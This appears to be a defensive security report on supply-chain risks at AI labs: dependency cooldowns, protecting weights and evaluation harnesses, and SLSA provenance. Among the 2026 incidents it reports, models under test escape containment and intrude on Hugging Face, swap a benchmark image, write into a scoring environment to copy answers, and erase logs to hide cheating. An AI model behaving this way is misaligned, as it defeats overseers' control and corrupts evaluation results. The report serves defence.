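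One day would have been enough in every case. But these are popular packages that many people watch, and a malicious release of an obscure one could last much longer. In *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), the software developer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have failed against the other two. Woodruff could only study attacks that somebody had found, so the real proportion of slow ones may be higher.

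Waiting for an ordinary update does little harm, so a seven-day delay is a sensible default for build machines, as long as there is a quick way to make exceptions.

Most of the main tools can now delay installing new releases. The JavaScript package manager pnpm added this option in September 2025, npm followed in February 2026, and pip and uv both offer it for Python. Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing an update. That doesn't cover packages a developer installs by hand, so the package manager needs the setting too.

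The delay settings go by at least fourteen different names, and they don't all use the same units. pnpm and Yarn count in minutes, while Bundler, for Ruby, counts in days. A seven-day delay is 10,080 in pnpm or Yarn and 7 in Bundler, so an engineer who writes 7 in a pnpm or Yarn file gets a delay of seven minutes. An assessor should check the number as well as whether the setting exists.

### What a delay misses

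A delay is based on a version's age, so it doesn't help when an attacker points an existing version tag to malicious code. Attackers did this to tj-actions and, in March 2026, to Trivy, a security scanner. A workflow that calls an action by its tag fetches whatever the tag points to, without checking its age.

Update tools can also misjudge a release's age. Dependabot dates an action by the commit behind its tag, not its release date. *Package managers need to cool down* gives the example of a tag made 100 days ago but released yesterday, which passes a seven-day check. So for actions, a lab needs commit pinning first, and a delay on changing the pins is a useful addition.

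A patient attacker can also publish code that does nothing suspicious until the waiting period is over. Datadog, a monitoring company, points out that a delay does not protect against ordinary security flaws, because those are in versions that people have used for months.

Exceptions are another weak point. Several tools let a project exempt packages it trusts, but the Axios and Mistral releases came from publishers that most people would have trusted. The attackers had taken over the means of publishing, so the packages carried the publishers' real names. Exempting one exact version for a stated reason is safer than exempting a publisher.

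### Urgent fixes

The most obvious drawback of a delay is that it holds back good releases along with bad ones. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting delays urgent fixes and attacks alike. Sonatype sells a competing product, a filter that quarantines suspicious packages, but the point is correct. Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, describes a seven-day delay as having zero cost, which is too generous, because a lab that waits a week to fix a flaw attackers are already using makes itself less safe.

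Toolmakers have dealt with this in different ways:

- Dependabot's security updates skip the delay, and the tool also switches off the delay in pnpm and Yarn for those updates.
- Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay when the version in use has a published security advisory.
- Cargo, the Rust package manager, is testing a design in which the developer asks for one exact new version and the lockfile records the choice.

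Cargo's approach suits a lab best because someone has to look at the particular release, and no standing exemption remains for people to forget. The automatic methods are faster and probably better for most software. For machines that can reach signing keys or unreleased models, a person should check that the fix really comes from the project and that its contents match its description. This needn't take more than an hour for a small package.

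### Who installs first

A harder objection is that somebody has to find the malware. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that those who wait to install new releases rely on those who don't. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Paterson, who wrote the piece, thinks this can't be a sensible or moral system for a whole ecosystem. If everyone waited a week, the malware might go unnoticed for a week longer.

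How serious this is depends on who finds the attacks. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison summarises Woodruff's view that people usually spot them within hours. Security companies do much of that work, and they can examine a package as soon as it appears, without waiting for a customer to install it. But their scanners recognise only signs they have rules for, as Datadog concedes about its own, and StepSecurity caught the tj-actions attack from the behaviour of code that was already running. So Paterson is partly right, because longer delays everywhere would remove some of the early warnings, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

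Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new version for a while before anyone can install it. Debian, a version of Linux, has long made packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooling-off periods, spare each project from configuring its own, and give scanners a fixed period to check each version. But the registries would have to agree to it, and urgent fixes would still need a way around it.

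A lab can't make npm or PyPI hold new releases in a queue, but it can help find malicious ones instead of relying on others to do so. It could install new releases of its dependencies as soon as they appear, on an isolated machine with fake credentials, record all network connections, and report anything suspicious to the registry. This would cost a frontier lab very little and would reveal some malware that scanners' rules don't cover.

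### Editor extensions and employees' computers

The worm entered both OpenAI and Mistral through employees' devices. A lab that applies all these rules to its build jobs but lets its engineers install what they like therefore leaves that route open.

GitHub had the same problem that month. An employee installed a malicious VS Code extension, and attackers copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, according to ThaiCERT's *GitHub Confirms Data Breach Caused by Malicious VS Code Extension* (2026). CPO Magazine identifies the extension as Nx Console, a legitimate tool with more than two million installs. The tampered version was available only briefly, but it is thought to have reached many users in that time because VS Code updates extensions automatically.

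VS Code's two-hour delay applies to those automatic updates, but not when someone presses the update button or installs an extension for the first time. Extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI also skip it. Administrators can set a longer delay for the whole company, and a lab should choose at least a day. The lab should also keep a list of permitted extensions, since an extension can generally read whatever its user can.

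An assessor can test most of this without reading any policy. On an engineer's laptop chosen at random, the assessor tries to install, through the package manager, a harmless package that the lab published to the public registry an hour earlier, then tries again with the laptop's settings removed. The first attempt should fail because the package is too new to pass the delay. If the second succeeds, only the laptop's settings enforce the delay, and any computer that missed the rollout has no protection.

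## Protecting training code, model weights and evaluation harnesses

An intruder who steals a credential from a build job or an engineer's laptop still has to reach the model. The table compares what an intruder could do with each asset and what companies or reporters have documented.

| Asset | With read access | With write access | Documented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Copy the lab's methods and any credentials left in the code | Change how the next model behaves | Theft of credentials from OpenAI's repositories and of private code from Hugging Face |
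| Model weights | Run the model without the lab | Replace or alter the model that users get | Unauthorised use of a restricted Anthropic model |
| Evaluation harness | Learn the test questions, and perhaps train a model to pass them | Make a faulty or unsafe model pass | A substituted benchmark image at OpenAI, with no sign that it ran |

None of these companies has reported that anyone altered its weights or that an outsider changed an evaluation score. This is only mild reassurance, because an altered model would be much harder to notice than a stolen password.

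### Training code

PyTorch Lightning is a Python package from Lightning AI that handles the routine parts of a training program, such as spreading work across GPUs and saving checkpoints, which are periodic copies of the weights. On April 30, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on PyPI.

Lightning AI's advisory, also listed as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes the added code as consistent with credential harvesting. The company told anyone who had installed either version to assume that the environment was compromised, replace its API keys, access tokens, SSH keys and service account credentials, rebuild affected systems from a clean state, and go back to version 2.6.1. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that the attackers had taken over the publisher's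 account, and that the code published infected package versions as well as gathering credentials. When Lightning AI last updated its advisory, on May 12, it had not confirmed the account takeover and still listed the cause as under investigation.

The advisory gives no times for the upload or the removal. Lightning AI first issued it on the day of the upload, so the versions were probably live for hours, and a one-day cooling-off period would probably have kept them out. The Python community's own advisory database had no entry for them until June 29, 60 days later. A lab that had installed one of the versions and relied on that database alone would have left the thieves two months to use its credentials.

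The documented effect of the malicious April versions of Lightning is credential theft, but the same access could probably have reached a model. Lightning runs inside the training program, so malicious code in it can read whatever the program reads, including the training code and data, and can write to the checkpoints. Nobody has reported that the April versions touched a checkpoint, and attackers looking for credentials had little reason to touch one.

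Two-person review, the usual protection for training code, would have missed this attack because nobody at the lab wrote the change. Review protects only the lab's own code, and only if two people actually read each change. At PyTorch in 2023, one bot account could propose a change and another could approve it. Even honest reviewers may pass a subtle change, since a line that drops one category of training data looks much like ordinary data cleaning.

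Labs can't review every experiment, because researchers edit their code all day. Labs can instead let them run unreviewed code in small experiments, under an identity that can't write to the storage for release candidates. Any run whose weights might reach users should start from a reviewed commit, with its dependencies fixed by a lockfile, and the lab should record the commit and lockfile with the finished weights. The identity that carries out the run should be able to read the code but not change it, because otherwise malware in a package like Lightning could edit the code for the next run.

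Read access is harder to restrict, because engineers need it to do their jobs. The sellers of Mistral's code claimed to have training repositories. OpenAI lost only credentials to the malware on two employees' computers in May, but a thief who wanted the code would have had the same access. Giving each engineer only the repositories they work on would reduce how much code a thief could take, but it would cause some irritation and slow collaboration.

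### Model weights

#### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral is a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026 it told Anthropic, as part of a bug bounty programme, that its AI agents had entered the company's internal systems. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents got in within 12 hours by exploiting third-party business software, and that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

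Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not accessed users' conversations, source code or model weights.

According to Anthropic's reply, as reported in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also disabled the affected business software until the vendors confirmed a fix.

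Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, read the report at the *Washington Post*'s invitation and thought the problem was serious. He called connections to outside software a problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have handled its vendors better.

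The intruders did not come through a build system, but the case is still relevant to separation, since attackers with a foothold in the business systems did not get the weights. That could be because Anthropic's barriers were strong, or because Cathedral never tried to cross them, which is plausible for researchers who have to follow a programme's rules. The Slack messages are a reason for caution. Some of them discussed advanced AI models, and an intruder can learn from staff chat where things are and who has access to them.

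#### Reaching a model without its weights

Someone can also misuse a model without copying it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces unauthorised use of a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI companies, and that breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source package. If this is right, the path from the package to the model ran through several companies and depended partly on human carelessness. Separating build machines from weight storage would not have prevented the misuse. Anthropic would have needed to control who could use the model, including at its contractors.

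Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on October 23 criminals attacked a cloud provider hosting research and development machines for Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own workload. They gained access to internal data, invoices, datasets and what the report calls other AI-related data. A lab that rents research machines therefore has to count the provider's administrators among those who could reach the weights.

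#### What the companies ruled out

OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability in July 2026 when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies published accounts, which can be compared with OpenAI's statement in May and Anthropic's in October.

| Incident | What the intruder reached | What the company ruled out | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
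| OpenAI, May | Code repositories that two employees could read | Theft of anything there except limited credentials; compromise of intellectual property | "Confirmed" the first; "no evidence" of the second |
| Hugging Face, July | Internal datasets, credentials and private code | Tampering with public models and datasets; tampering with its packages and container images | "No evidence" of the first; "verified clean" for the second |
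| OpenAI's research environment, July | Tokens linked to its secret store, identity service and CI platform | Impact on customer data, or on how its products worked | Flat denial |
| Anthropic, October | Sales, human resources and IT systems | Access to user conversations, source code and weights | Flat denial |

Of these statements, only Anthropic's rules out access to weights by name. OpenAI's phrase "intellectual property" in May presumably includes them.

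The difference in wording matters most in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes packages and images as "verified clean" but reports only "no evidence of tampering" with public models. The first phrase implies a comparison with a known good copy, while the second implies only that a search found nothing. Hugging Face hosts a vast number of models uploaded by other people, so it may have had no independent copy to compare them with.

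#### Why "no evidence" is weaker than separation

A company that reports no evidence of access has looked through its records and found no trace. How much this lowers the chance of a breach depends on how likely the records were to show one. If the chance that an intruder reached the weights was 10% before the search, and the logs would reveal such access half the time, a clean search lowers the chance only to about 5%. If the logs would reveal it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. With a starting chance *p* and a detection rate *d*, the remaining chance is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

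Companies rarely publish anything that would let outsiders estimate *d*, and there are reasons to think it's often low:

- In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had entered three real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Two of them told Anthropic that they had not previously detected it, Fortune (2026) reported.
- At OpenAI, a monitoring alert on June 27 led responders to the evaluation behind July's intrusion, but the on-call staff advised that it needn't stop. On July 5 responders found a serious compromise in the research environment, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion only on July 20.
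- Hugging Face's first statement mentioned internal datasets and credentials. According to OpenAI, its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from, which is better than most victims have, and said at the time that its assessment was incomplete.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler writes in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that the party holding the records may not review them until an outsider prompts it to. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic told reporters that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the same flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic's monitoring caught only part of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, so a quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed.

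Separating build systems from weight storage gives a company assurance that doesn't depend on an intruder having left traces. If the stolen identity had no permission to open the storage and the network had no route to it, the company can show this from its settings and by testing the connection.

Protecting model weights depends on checking indirect routes. OpenAI's test workloads had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that did. A lab has to check for similar routes to its weights, for example whether a build machine can reach the secret store and whether anything stored there gives access to the weights.

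Customers usually see only the public statement. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* discusses what organisations should keep on file when an AI supplier reports an incident. It would be sensible to keep the statement along with the supplier's answers about which logs covered the affected asset, how far back they went, and whether the intruder could have changed them.

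#### Keeping build machines away from the weights

**Build and test jobs should have no route to unreleased weights.** Most tests don't need them. A model with the same architecture and random weights is enough to check that software loads it and runs at the right speed, and a public model can be used to check accuracy. When a new version is ready, the servers that run the model can fetch the approved weights themselves, under an identity that no build job can use.

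For jobs that need the real weights, a limit on outgoing traffic helps. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but a limit of 100 megabits per second would stretch this to 22 hours and give the security team time to notice. The same limit would hardly protect source code, because the five gigabytes that Mistral's attackers offered for sale could be copied in under seven minutes.

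The lab also needs to know where every copy of the weights is. After the July incident, OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved and locked down their weights. It then found another checkpoint from the family and shut that down on July 29. It moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began replacing their encryption keys. Other labs probably have stray checkpoints, given that OpenAI took six days to find one during an emergency.

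#### Signed model files

Signing protects weights against replacement but does nothing to stop theft. It works in much the same way as signing a software release:

1. When training ends, a job calculates a hash of every weight file. Large models consist of many files.
2. The job writes the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. A signing service signs the manifest, after a person approves the request.
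4. Before a server loads the model, it recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

Because the manifest covers the whole set, the check also catches a missing file or one swapped in from an older version. An intruder who could write to the storage but not use the signing service could not produce a valid manifest.

An intruder who replaces a weight file could do more than change the model's answers. Some older weight file formats can run code when a program opens them, so the replacement could give the intruder control of every server that loads it. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only data.

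Hashing a terabyte of weights at two gigabytes per second takes about eight minutes, so an operator restarting hundreds of servers will be tempted to skip the check. It's reasonable to check the files once, when they arrive on a server, and then keep them on a disk that the serving program can't write to. Labs also alter weights legitimately, for instance by storing the numbers at lower precision to save memory. Each altered version needs its own manifest, with a record of the version it came from.

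As with signed apps, if malicious code in a training package altered the checkpoints before they were signed, the signature would cover the altered files. A signature from the original developer is still valuable for models downloaded from a public site, because users can check the files for tampering themselves instead of relying on the host to detect it.

### Evaluation harnesses

Two widely used harnesses, EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, are open-source Python packages installed from PyPI. Their security depends on their maintainers' accounts and release workflows, just as Lightning's does. Many of their tests also download questions from Hugging Face, so a lab needs to pin the versions of both the harness and the question set. The lab should also find out who can merge changes to the harness and whether a person approves each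 release.

An evaluation harness also needs access to the model under test, which may be unreleased. If the harness loads the weights itself, malicious code in it can read them. Sending prompts to a separate server that holds the weights is safer, because the harness then receives only the model's answers. This takes little extra work because labs already serve models to customers this way.

#### Tampering from inside the test

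The best-documented attempts at tampering came from the models under test. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted benchmark image in an internal cache with their own version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image. If its systems had started a new test from that image, the agents' code would have run instead of the real benchmark. Labs can prevent this by referring to images by their hash and refusing any that a trusted builder hasn't signed.

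During training, one agent was given the task of recreating a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the answer exactly and received a reward, and the training process then reinforced the behaviour. This is a documented case of write access to a scoring environment affecting a model, though the model gained that access itself and no build system was involved. OpenAI found that cheating of various kinds had increased over the training runs that led to the July incident, mostly through finding answers on public websites or in version histories.

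OpenAI also saw models try to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. A lab therefore has to protect its evaluation harness from the model as well as from outsiders. The scoring program should run on a machine that the model can't write to, and a separate system should copy the logs as the test produces them.

#### Independent re-runs

A second team can catch tampering by repeating the evaluation. That team should use its own machines, install the harness from a reviewed commit and check the signature on the weights, because a re-run that shares the first team's packages or caches could reproduce the same error.

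Comparing total scores isn't enough to detect tampering. On a test of 1,000 questions where a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the scores of two untampered runs could differ by 3.5 percentage points. Real models answer many questions the same way every time, so the usual gap is smaller, but tampering could still change a score by less than that gap. The team should compare answers question by question and investigate any group of questions where the results changed in one direction.

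Fully re-running long tasks takes a lot of compute. Saving every answer from the first run and scoring the saved answers with a separate copy of the scoring program takes less. This would expose altered scoring code but not altered questions or a substituted model. It makes sense to re-score everything and reserve full re-runs for the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release. On those tests, an attacker or a cheating model may want a lower score, since a model that seems bad at dangerous tasks faces fewer restrictions.

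### OpenAI's changes to its research environment

In its August 2026 technical report on the July incident, OpenAI found that a shared internal package mirror had been a weak point in its research environment. Mirrors still help keep out bad packages, but many jobs can reach them, so a lab should guard its mirror as closely as its build servers.

OpenAI lists these changes, among others:

- It is restricting outgoing connections from research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, and closing indirect routes through shared services and cloud connections. High-risk workloads may not have direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific tasks.
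- Independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls should stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own limits.
- Untrusted model code must run inside virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network isolation.
- It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.
- It is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in the research environment.
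- It is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when touched, and alerts for unusually large transfers.
- It is building a way to stop evaluations quickly by type of workload, agent or task.

Together, these changes should also protect the weights, though OpenAI designed them mainly to contain its models. The alerts for large transfers could reveal someone copying a model, and limiting a build machine's outgoing routes makes it harder to steal one from there. Several of the changes were still under way in August, so an assessor should ask which are now in force, and on which clusters.

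OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight, already knowing the signs of the incident. In June, staff received the alert but let the evaluation continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the faster warning.

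## Checking build provenance with SLSA

Delaying and pinning dependencies lets a lab control when outside code enters, but doesn't show where the code came from. Provenance is a signed record of a file's source and build, and checking it lets a user reject a package built somewhere unexpected. However, the malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 had valid provenance, so a lab needs to know exactly what a valid record proves.

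The main standard for provenance is SLSA, a community project within the Open Source Security Foundation. Its current specification, version 1.2, has two tracks. The build track grades how well a platform protects builds and their records from tampering. The source track, new in version 1.2, grades how a project controls changes to its code.

### What the record contains and who signs it

SLSA defines a build platform as everything that can influence a build, including the people and organisations that run the platform. The platform's control plane starts each job, and the job should not be able to change the control plane. The table shows who fills in each part of the provenance record at the highest build level.

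| Part of the record | Contents | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Names and hashes of the files that the build produced | The job may do it |
| Builder | The platform that ran the build | The control plane |
| External parameters | Everything the user chose, such as the repository, branch and workflow file | The control plane, leaving nothing out |
| Resolved dependencies | Outside files that the build fetched | The job may do it, and the list may be incomplete |

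The specification lets the job supply the hashes because any job could produce a given file by copying it. If a stranger's job submits the hash of someone else's package, the record still shows the stranger's repository, so a user who checks the repository will reject it. The danger is malicious code running inside the official job, which can get an official record for any file.

For npm packages, the release job uses its short-lived identity token to get a certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service, so nobody has to store a signing key. The signature proves only that whoever made it held that workflow's token. SLSA recommends recording each attestation (a signed statement about a file, such as provenance) in a public log that nobody can rewrite, so a project can look for attestations it did not expect.

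### Checking a package against its expected origin

A full check has five steps:

1. Confirm that the signature is valid and comes from a builder on the user's own list of trusted builders.
2. Confirm that the hash of the downloaded file matches the hash in the record.
3. Compare the repository with the official one for that package.
4. Compare the branch and the workflow file with those the project uses for releases.
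5. Reject the package if the record has any external parameter that the user doesn't recognise.

For example, a user verifying a package from TanStack's router repository would expect the repository TanStack/router, the workflow release.yml, the branch main and a runner hosted by GitHub. A build of the same repository from an experimental branch, or with a debugging workflow, should fail verification even though its signature is genuine.

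The lab needs a reliable source for these expected values. The project can publish them, or the package name can identify the repository, as it does in Go. Otherwise, the lab can trust the values from the first version it uses and raise an alert when a later version's values differ. This last method is easy to start with and is probably the only practical choice for a lab with hundreds of dependencies. Two people should approve any change to the stored values, because an attacker who can edit them can make a bad package pass the check.

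A registry can check a package's provenance when someone uploads it, which protects all the registry's users unless the registry itself is compromised. A lab can repeat the check on its internal mirror before admitting a version. The mirror can then issue a verification summary, a short signed statement that the package passed, so that each build machine doesn't have to repeat the check.

SLSA's threat model for these checks assumes an attacker who can start builds and upload to the registry, but who can't write to the source repository and has no insider access. The attackers behind the GhostAction, Gheist and wfx-loot campaigns had write access through stolen credentials, so checking a build against its repository would not necessarily have exposed them.

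### Build levels, requirement by requirement

Build Level 0 means no provenance at all. The other levels add requirements as follows.

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record exists and identifies the output by its hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users can verify who signed the record | No | Yes | Yes |
| The platform protects the record from the job | No | Yes, but with no minimum strength | Yes, strongly |
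| The build runs on a hosted platform, not someone's own computer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The platform isolates builds from one another | No | No | Yes |

Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a release from a commit that isn't in the official repository, but anyone can forge the provenance record. Level 2 prevents tampering after the build and deters people with something to lose, such as employees, though a determined attacker may find it easy to get around. SLSA's *Build* recommends Level 3 for most software releases but says that reaching it usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms.

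Most of the extra work at Level 3 is isolation, which the specification breaks into five rules:

- A job can't reach the platform's own secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- Jobs running at the same time can't affect each other, for instance by altering another job's memory.
- A job can't leave anything behind that affects a later job, so every build needs a fresh environment.
- A job can't put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
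- The platform offers no remote access to a running build unless the provenance lists it.

PyTorch's persistent runners in 2023 broke the rule requiring fresh environments, and the shared caches at Ultralytics, Angular and TanStack broke the rule against false cache entries. These rules apply even between two builds of the same project. vLLM lets only main-branch builders write to its compiler cache, but this probably would not satisfy Level 3, because one main-branch build could still plant a file for the next. SLSA requires a build to produce the same output whether or not it uses the cache.

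Level 3 covers the build platform and doesn't prevent a project from running a risky build. It also applies to one package at a time, so a package at Level 3 can contain dependencies at Level 0. SLSA allows this on the grounds that requiring every dependency to match would leave projects unable to start.

### How self-hosted runners fare

A self-hosted runner can meet SLSA's requirement for a hosted platform, because SLSA accepts dedicated infrastructure and excludes only individual workstations. Whether the runner meets further requirements depends on which machine produces the provenance.

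| Arrangement | What has to meet the level |
|---|---|
| The platform produces the provenance and only sends tasks to the runner | The platform |
| The runner produces the provenance | The runner |
| Both supply information, or the platform gives the runner credentials for signing | Both |

A self-hosted runner that signs with a GitHub identity token falls into the last row, so both GitHub and the operator have to meet the isolation rules. Most persistent runners would fail them. A machine rebuilt for each job meets the rule on fresh environments, but the operator still has to check caches, remote access and the protection of secrets.

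The first row is too lenient for a lab. An intruder on the runner could replace the finished file, and the platform's record would cover the replacement while still listing the correct repository and workflow. A lab should apply the isolation rules to any machine that builds its releases, whichever system signs the record.

The SLSA project is working on this gap with a draft Build Environment track, which would extend provenance to the build machine itself, including how its disk image was created, how the platform deployed the image and what hardware it ran on. Until the track is final, an assessor has to ask the platform's operator about the build environment. SLSA's suggested questions include how long a compromised environment could stay active, how the caches get their contents, and roughly how many employees could use privileged access to alter a build. An operator can publish its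 own answers or hire an outside auditor. For a lab's internal platform, the auditor is worth paying for, since nobody outside the lab could otherwise check the answers.

Anyone who donates build machines becomes part of the build platform. If a project built its releases on machines donated by several companies, its users would be trusting every company's administrators, even though the provenance might show only one builder name.

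### The source track

Build provenance shows which commit an artifact was built from, but someone may have added malicious code in that commit. SLSA's source track covers how code gets into a repository.

| Source level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses a version control system that gives each state of the code a fixed identifier |
| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history or move release tags, and the system issues a signed record of each change |
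| 3 | The system enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches and produces evidence that it did so without a break |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

Source Level 2 bans moving tags, which directly addresses the attack on tj-actions. At Level 3, disabling a rule even briefly resets the record for that rule, so a project can't claim a year of enforced testing if an administrator turned off the tests during that year. This helps an assessor, who would otherwise see only the current settings.

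Level 4 would have ruled out PyTorch's pair of bot accounts, because the specification requires a project to ensure that nobody controls two accounts with review rights. It also requires a new review when a proposal changes after approval, and Angular had exempted its bot from that rule.

The specification is slightly inconsistent about bots, though. It allows a project to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, and names Dependabot as an example, but its list of threats recommends human review of robots' changes. The stricter position is better, because SLSA defines a trusted robot as one whose identity and code no single person can influence, and Khan obtained the token of Angular's bot in a day.

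SLSA acknowledges that even Level 4 doesn't address two reviewers who conspire, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a change written to look harmless. The detailed source records also have no standard format, so most users would have to rely on the summary that the code host issues.

### What TanStack's valid provenance proved

Build Level 3 forbids cache poisoning, the technique that got the attacker's code into TanStack's release job, yet many reports said that the malicious packages carried provenance at that level. Borecraft (2026), for example, called the attack the first documented npm worm with valid Level 3 provenance. If this were right, it would cast serious doubt on the standard.

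The provenance records were genuine, but the SLSA level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, as Lewis, Simon and Skogman (2023) explained in *Bringing Improved Supply Chain Security to the Node.js Ecosystem* when GitHub introduced it. They offered a separate Level 3 builder at the same time. GitHub's general-purpose attestations also reach only Level 2, a limit Lewis sets out to explain in *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations*.

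The mistake was easy to make because the provenance record doesn't include a level. Each user looks the level up in their own list of trusted builders, which gives the highest level they accept from each. The same record can therefore be valid at Level 2 for one user and at Level 3 for another who trusts the builder too much.

SLSA (2026) lists three isolation rules that the TanStack build broke:

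- An earlier run poisoned the cache.
- The build exposed the identity used for signing.
- The attacker's code persisted from one run to the next.

The first and last are the same fault, since the code persisted through the cache. But breaking one rule is enough to rule out Level 3, so SLSA's conclusion is sound.

Patch Day Alert (2026) also doubted that TanStack's pipeline was ever at Level 3. The doubt was justified, but it rested on the claim that Level 3 requires builds to be hermetic (run without network access) and reproducible. SLSA version 1.2 requires neither at that level. Both requirements date from an early draft and may return in a future Level 4.

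GitHub's platform fell short of SLSA Level 3, which npm had never claimed for its provenance, and many users took proof of origin as proof of safety, so the standard itself did not fail.

The users' mistake matters more, because a better platform wouldn't correct it. If the malicious Axios version in OpenAI's signing workflow had altered the ChatGPT app before signing, a perfect Level 3 platform would still have accurately recorded that OpenAI's workflow built the app from OpenAI's source. The current version of SLSA does not explicitly address malicious dependencies, though it suggests checking the provenance of build tools and other dependencies in the same way.

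GitHub has since narrowed the gap with a June change to cache permissions, described in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), that blocks the route TanStack's attacker used. But a trusted job that runs a malicious dependency can presumably still write to the cache, which Level 3 also prohibits.

GitHub (2026) also changed its standard action for fetching code so that version 7 blocks the common ways of fetching an outsider's code inside a privileged workflow. GitHub planned to add the same protection to older supported versions on July 16. Projects that use a movable tag would receive it automatically, but those that follow the recommended practice of pinning the action to a commit have to update the pin themselves.

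### The argument over who controls the runner

Critics argue that whoever controls the runner controls the attestation. Security Horror (2026), a personal blog, argues that SLSA did what it promised in the TanStack case, but that the industry had sold packages with provenance as inherently trustworthy. If an attacker has compromised the build environment, the provenance record accurately describes a compromised build. Endor Labs (2026) points out that TanStack had done everything right on paper, with two-factor login for every maintainer, trusted publishing and signed provenance on each release.

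SLSA's reply accepts much of this criticism. It describes provenance as evidence of what happened, and says somebody still has to decide whether that was good enough. Mike Lieberman had made a similar point on the SLSA blog in 2022, warning in *SLSA Is No Free Lunch* that generating an attestation doesn't automatically protect a pipeline.

How much an attacker gains by controlling a runner depends on the SLSA build level. At Level 2, according to SLSA, users have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline. At Level 3, they trust the platform to isolate the signing identity from the build and builds from one another. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that somebody else maintains, which moves the trust to whoever controls that workflow.

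The critics are right that code running inside the official build can always get a valid record for a malicious file, because at every level the job may supply the hashes of its own output. But at Level 3 an intruder in one job can't forge the repository named in the record, use the signing identity or affect the next build. So an outsider would have to get code into the release job, which is much harder than getting it into a job that measures package size.

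### Testing the incidents against a provenance check

The table shows what would have happened if each project had published Level 2 provenance for every genuine release, and the lab had rejected any version whose provenance was missing or did not match the expected builder, repository, branch and workflow. "Blocked" means the lab would never have installed the bad version. "Revealed" means someone could have found the problem from the provenance afterwards.

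| Incident | How the bad code got out, or could have | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 2023 (research only) | Stolen keys allowed uploads to release storage | Blocked | An altered file would not match any official record. A change to the source or to the official build would have been missed |
| tj-actions, 2025 | The attacker moved version tags to a malicious commit | Missed | Workflows fetch an action as source code, so there is no build to record. Source Level 2 forbids moving tags |
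| Trivy, March 2026 | Attackers moved a version tag | Missed | As for tj-actions |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious release | Blocked if the upload bypassed the official workflow | The version would have had no matching record |
| Axios, March 2026 | Attackers published through a maintainer's account | Blocked | A personal account can't produce a record from the official workflow |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Malicious code ran inside the official release workflow | Missed, then revealed | Every expected value matched, but the run had failed |
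| Mistral, May 2026 | A worm republished the packages, apparently from a developer's device | Probably blocked | The worm could not sign as Mistral's workflow from there |
| Lightning, April 2026 | Attackers reportedly took over the publisher's account | Probably blocked | As for Axios, if the reports are right |

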